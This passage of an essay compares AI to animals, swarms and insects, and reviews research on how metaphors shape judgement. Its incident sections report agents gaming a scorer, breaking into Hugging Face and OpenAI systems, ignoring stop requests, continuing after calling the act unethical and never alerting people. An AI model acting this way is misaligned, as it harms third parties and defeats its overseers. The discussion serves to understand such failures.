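The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

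Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they thought an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work. Agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other. Some that were nearly out of time agreed to try things that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result.

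The agents often coordinated poorly. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and that this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but on either account the agents wanted a better score, which they didn't get. OpenAI's scorer never checked how they had found their answers, so they could have submitted the ones they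 already had.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the incident, also saw no wish to do damage. His biggest takeaway was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). His comment is useful evidence of how the attack looked to Hugging Face, but he made it about four weeks before METR published its findings on motive.

### How the comparisons did

Hawking's anthill fits the incident best. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have something useful, and they became less interested partly because they found little. But unlike an engineer who never notices the ants, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Most of these carried on anyway. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Others refused to join. The researchers found only three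 to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

There was little sign of anything like a tiger's urge to kill. The investigators found that agents often tried to get past automatic checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people, although they admit that the AI systems helping them could have missed some cases. OpenAI also looked back at a training run that had contributed to the internal model, and found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during the run, as did unauthorized communication between agents. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. New and dangerous behaviour therefore appeared as the system developed, as Hinton feared, but OpenAI's training had encouraged it.

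The setting also mattered more than it would with a tiger. When OpenAI repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, attempts to break into other systems could be more than 100 times rarer. This partly supports comparing AI to a dog, which may behave well at home and chase sheep in a field. Training GPT-5.6 Sol to be helpful and friendly to users didn't reliably protect third parties, because some copies still joined the attack when they were running with fewer safeguards.

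Hinton hopes that AI will care for people as a mother cares for a baby. The agents wrote about helping others, but they meant other agents. One used the word "altruistic" for sending information that it would never benefit from. We don't know whether any feeling lay behind the word, but the behaviour was cooperative, and it benefited the wrong group. Anyone who trains an AI to care has to make sure it cares about the right people, and the comparison with a mother doesn't help much with that.

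Unlike gorillas, people didn't permanently lose control. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter there suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. The incident can still be a warning if the commenter is right, because a system that tries this hard is dangerous even if it has no other goal.

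The incident partly fits Barnett's expectation that our engineering would directly determine how AI systems behave. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to seek each other out because it had trained models to work together on shared tasks. But it hadn't expected them to do this across separate tasks or without permission.

### Was it a swarm?

The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", according to OpenAI, and it is natural to think of bees or ants. A honeybee colony can do things that no single bee could manage, and so could the agents. But the two groups work differently:

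| | Honeybee colony | The agents |
|---|---|---|
| What members have in common | A mother, and sometimes a father | The same parameters, in about 95% of cases |
| How they communicate | Scents, dances and vibrations with fairly fixed meanings | Text and files, which can contain almost anything |
| Who gives orders | Nobody, including the queen | A few agents that assign work to others |

Kinship explains why a worker bee will die to defend her colony. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that evolution can favour helping a relative at a cost to oneself when

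r × b > c

Here r is how closely the two are related, b is how many more offspring the relative has because of the help, and c is how many fewer the helper has. Among honeybees, r is 0.75 for full sisters and 0.25 for half-sisters. Most workers in a hive are half-sisters, because the queen mates with about a dozen males. A worker has few or no offspring of her own to lose, so even a small benefit to the colony can outweigh her loss.

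Hamilton's rule works through inheritance. Genes for helping spread because the relatives who get help have more offspring. An agent that helps another copy doesn't cause there to be more copies, since OpenAI decides how many to run. So even if identical copies of a model are given a relatedness (r) of 1, they have no evolved reason to make sacrifices for each other. OpenAI's explanation, that they had learned to cooperate in training, is more plausible. It also fits the fact that copies of a different model joined in.

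Agents often understood very short, cryptic messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, already shared a lot of context. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. If copies tend to have the same good ideas, they will probably tend to make the same mistakes too. For example, the whole group spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist.

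Ants can also fail as a group. In 1944 the psychologist Theodore Schneirla described army ants that had lost their way and followed each other in a circle until most of them died. Each ant was following the trail of the one in front, which normally works.

The cooperation was most like that of insects in how it began. In 1959 the French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé used the word "stigmergy" for the way termites coordinate their building. A termite changes the nest, and the change prompts other termites to add to it, so they don't need a plan or a leader. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often started when an agent left a note, usually for itself. Another agent found the note and inferred that it could leave messages there too.

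An ant that finds food leaves a scent on its way home, and other ants follow the scent and add to it, so the trail soon gets busy. The attack grew in much the same way. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved when one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and within hours over 90% were. So we should expect groups of agents, like ants, to rush towards whatever seems to be working. Most ant trails fade once the food runs out, but messages on the board stayed until somebody removed them, so a bad idea could last longer.

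An insect colony can also lose a few workers without much effect, but this may not be true of a group of AI agents. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. They included all 11 that an AI system had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity then dropped sharply. Hundreds of other agents stopped around the same time, and the attack hadn't achieved its aim, so we can't tell how much the loss of the coordinators mattered. Still, a group that depends on coordinators is vulnerable to losing them.

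Text also lets agents argue by giving reasons, whereas honeybees object more simply. In 2012, Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported that scouts choosing a new nest site butt bees dancing for a rival site, which makes the dancers more likely to stop. When one AI agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, or manipulating people to get into a system, and the first dropped it. In another case, an agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

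## What these comparisons do to people's judgement

Kempt and Lavie worry that comparing AI to a parrot makes people complacent, and Barnett complains that comparing it to a dangerous animal frightens people without giving them a reason. All three assume that a comparison can change what people believe about AI. Psychologists have generally found that metaphors change people's opinions on other subjects, mainly in politics. The size of the effect is less certain, because later experiments on the most famous example found a much smaller effect than the first ones did, or none.

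### Crime as a beast or a virus

The psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who read about a beast wanted more enforcement, such as extra police or longer sentences. Only 56% of those who read about a virus did, and the rest preferred to deal with causes such as poverty and bad schools. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, while most pointed to the statistics.

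In a second experiment, changing one word in the first sentence had almost as large an effect. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word had no effect, and neither did putting the metaphor in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people take in what follows. For example, a remark that the city's "defense systems have weakened" may suggest different things to someone thinking of a virus and someone thinking of a wild animal.

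Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) later looked for the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and did not find it. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, adding a version of the text that simply called crime a problem. People favoured much the same measures whichever word they had read. In the two experiments that also asked for opinions beforehand, people became keener on enforcement after reading about rising crime, whatever the wording. Three of the experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, but the last had 1,026 participants.

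Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the problem lay with one of the five measures people could choose, neighbourhood watch programmes. People had rated these as slightly closer to enforcement than to social reform in 2011, but as closer to reform by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified this answer, the data from the largest Dutch experiment showed a small effect in the expected direction. Under the old classification, those data combined with their own new data showed an effect in the opposite direction. It is hard to put much trust in an effect that changes direction when one answer is reclassified.

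Their last experiment avoided this problem because it offered only two choices, more police patrols or better education. The table shows the share of people who chose enforcement in the main experiments. In the two experiments marked with an asterisk, people chose what to investigate, and the figure is the share who picked the police or the prisons.

| Experiment | Answers counted | After "beast" | After "virus" |
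|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word at the start | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, one word at the start* | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, one word at the end* | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, largest Dutch experiment, old classification | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, two choices | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In 2011 the pair reported that the metaphor mattered more than politics. It moved opinion by about 20 percentage points in two of the experiments, while Republicans differed from everyone else by 8 points. In the newer two-choice experiment, the metaphor moved opinion by about 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22, with 71% of Republicans choosing patrols compared with 49% of Democrats. If the newer figures are right, one word has some effect on what people want done about crime, but their politics matters nearly three times as much.

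People may not notice when a metaphor influences them. *Metaphors We Think With* showed that few people think the metaphor influenced them, and a later paper by the same two researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), reports that it influenced even people who couldn't remember it.

The best evidence that metaphors can change opinions comes from *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which pooled 91 results on political subjects, with 34,783 participants. Metaphorical descriptions shifted beliefs and attitudes more than non-metaphorical ones did. One of the three researchers had also worked on the Dutch experiments that found no effect, so the team did not consist only of people who already believed metaphors had an effect. The team also looked for unpublished studies, since researchers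 are more likely to publish an effect than the lack of one.

The effect was larger when a metaphor organized the whole message than when it appeared only in the wording. A news report can treat an election as a game without using sporting terms, for instance by concentrating on who is ahead. If this pattern also holds for AI, Hinton's story about raising a tiger cub should influence people more than a passing use of the word "parrot", but that is a guess based on research on politics.

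### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people in the United States to complete the sentence "AI is like". They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and matched the sample to the population by gender, ethnicity, education and age. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. A clustering program and the researchers together sorted most of these into 20 groups, including the following:

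| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Less common |
| An assistant | 8% | More common |
| A computer | 7% | Less common |
| A mirror or mimic | 4% | Less common |
| A teacher | 3% | More common |
| A friend | 2% | More common |
| An animal | 2% | No clear change |
| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

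The animals common in arguments about AI are evidently rare in most people's own descriptions of it. Only 210 people gave an answer in the animal group. Parrots don't have a group of their own, and the closest one, for things that reflect or imitate people, was shrinking. People also drew different lessons from the same animal. One person compared AI to a dog learning tricks, and another to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite.

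The researchers used language models to score each answer. To judge whether an answer made AI sound human, for example, a model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-sounding metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The average warmth score rose by 41%, while the average competence score fell by 8%. Some individual scores are odd. For example, the program counted "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but they are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

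People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. The figures for willingness to use AI were similar.

This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. Someone who already distrusts AI companies is more likely to think of a thief, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish which came first. They also asked for the metaphor before they asked about trust, so writing down "thief" may have influenced the answers about trust. Women and non-binary people gave more human-sounding metaphors than men did but trusted AI less, which doesn't fit the idea that sounding human makes AI seem trustworthy.

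### Giving one assistant different descriptions

An experiment can show whether a description affects people's judgement by changing only the description and keeping the system the same. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford did this with an assistant that they compared to anything from a toddler to an expert. Unknown to the users, people were writing the assistant's replies, and these writers didn't know which description each user had seen.

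*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. The more competent the description made the assistant sound, the less people wanted to keep using it. The most likely explanation is that they judged the assistant against their expectations, and an assistant compared to a toddler easily exceeds them. But people who hadn't yet tried the assistant were more attracted to one that sounded competent. People also cooperated more, and for longer, with an assistant that sounded warm.

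If this applies to current chatbots, calling one a parrot could discourage people from trying it but make a good answer seem more impressive to those who do. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, though, because few people in 2020 had used a chatbot that could hold a decent conversation. People who use one every day can draw on their own experience and may pay less attention to a label. The experiments also compared chatbots to people, so they don't show how a comparison to an animal would affect users.

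The 2024 study itself is much weaker evidence about the effects of metaphors. The four people who wrote it (an undergraduate, a doctoral student and two professors, from the United States, India and Egypt) collected metaphors for ChatGPT, answered seven questions about each and discussed their answers. This is a reasonable way to prepare a lesson, but it can only show how four people who think a lot about AI in education reacted, not how metaphors affect anyone else.

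Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which a mistaken picture of ChatGPT seems to have done harm. In May 2023 a university teacher in Texas pasted his students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it had, and the teacher accused the students of cheating. ChatGPT also gives this wrong answer about passages from *Crime and Punishment*. Gupta and colleagues think the teacher imagined a being that could remember what it had written. He may have, but a teacher could make the same mistake by thinking of ChatGPT as a search engine with a record of its own output.

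### Seeing people as language models

Comparing AI to the human mind can also change how people think about the mind. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) proposes that people may come to believe that human thought works like a large language model, and suggests two ways this could happen. People may reason that if a machine can talk as we do, perhaps we think as it does. This is the inference from similar outputs that Marcus objects to, applied to people instead of machines. They may also start to describe their own memories and mistakes as "training data" and "hallucination". People have made similar comparisons before, likening the mind to hydraulic machines and later to computers.

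Capraro thinks the belief could do harm in several ways. An employer who sees staff as producers of text might find it natural to replace them. A doctor might listen to what patients say and miss how ill they look. If we thought of a person's action as output from earlier inputs, we might be less likely to ask them for reasons or an apology.

All of this is hypothesis, and Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what it does. Altman's joke about stochastic parrots shows that the idea is circulating, but it is poor evidence of what the public thinks. The belief would also be hard to measure. Capraro defines it as a bias but accepts that people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, so a survey would have to distinguish people who merely notice this from people who think the mind does nothing else. A simple start would be to repeat Cheng's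 survey with the phrase "The human mind is like" and see whether language models become a more common answer.

### Describing what a system can do

One response is to use fewer comparisons. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend describing AI systems by how they are organized and which abilities they have demonstrated. They treat agency, understanding and consciousness as separate questions, so evidence for one doesn't automatically count for the others. They also warn that ordinary verbs can suggest answers to these questions. For example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT sound like someone who means what it says.

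Following this advice, a writer would say that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in Epoch's Erdős test, rather than that it thinks like a mathematician. The first description is duller, but readers can check it and are less likely to conclude that Astra also has a mathematician's judgement about which problems are worth solving.

But one can argue that nobody can describe an unfamiliar system without metaphor. "Artificial intelligence" is itself a metaphor, as Gupta and colleagues point out, and so is "neural network". Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue the goals people give it, but this still compares the system to a tool. In their crime research, Thibodeau and Boroditsky considered "problem" as a neutral replacement for "beast" or "virus", but found that it also changed the meaning and made the sentence less vivid.

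This is a good argument against hoping for perfectly neutral words, but the advice doesn't depend on them. "Solved" may suggest a human solver, yet people can agree on whether Astra's proofs passed the computer's check. A more serious limitation is that a list of demonstrated abilities doesn't cover what nobody has tested, and people often have to decide whether to rely on a system for something new. They need some basis for a guess, and a comparison is easier to remember than a list. Freire and colleagues offer a narrative review, not an experiment, so it is still unclear whether people given such descriptions make better decisions.

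### Different judgements and less accurate ones

There is no agreed right answer to how a city should reduce crime, so the beast and virus experiments could show that metaphors change people's judgements but not that they make them worse. Nor is there one for how much people should like an assistant or trust AI in general, so neither Cheng's survey nor Khadpe's experiments can show whether comparing AI to an animal makes people's judgements about it less accurate.

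Electricity is a good subject for testing how comparisons affect people's judgement, because questions about circuits have right answers. In 1983 the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner compared people who thought of an electric current as flowing water with people who thought of it as a moving crowd. Those who pictured water did better on questions about combining batteries, while those who pictured a crowd did better on questions about resistors, which they could imagine as gates.

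Researchers could do something similar with AI. They could tell some people that a chatbot is like a parrot, tell others that it is like a brain or a mirror, and give the rest only a few of its test results. Everyone would then predict which new tasks the chatbot could do, and the researchers would test it on those tasks and count the correct predictions. The mirror would help show whether any errors came from the comparison to an animal or just from the idea of imitation. The parrot comparison might well improve some predictions and worsen others. For example, it might lead people to predict correctly that the chatbot will calculate an answer to an impossible problem, but to predict wrongly that it will fail at a new olympiad problem.
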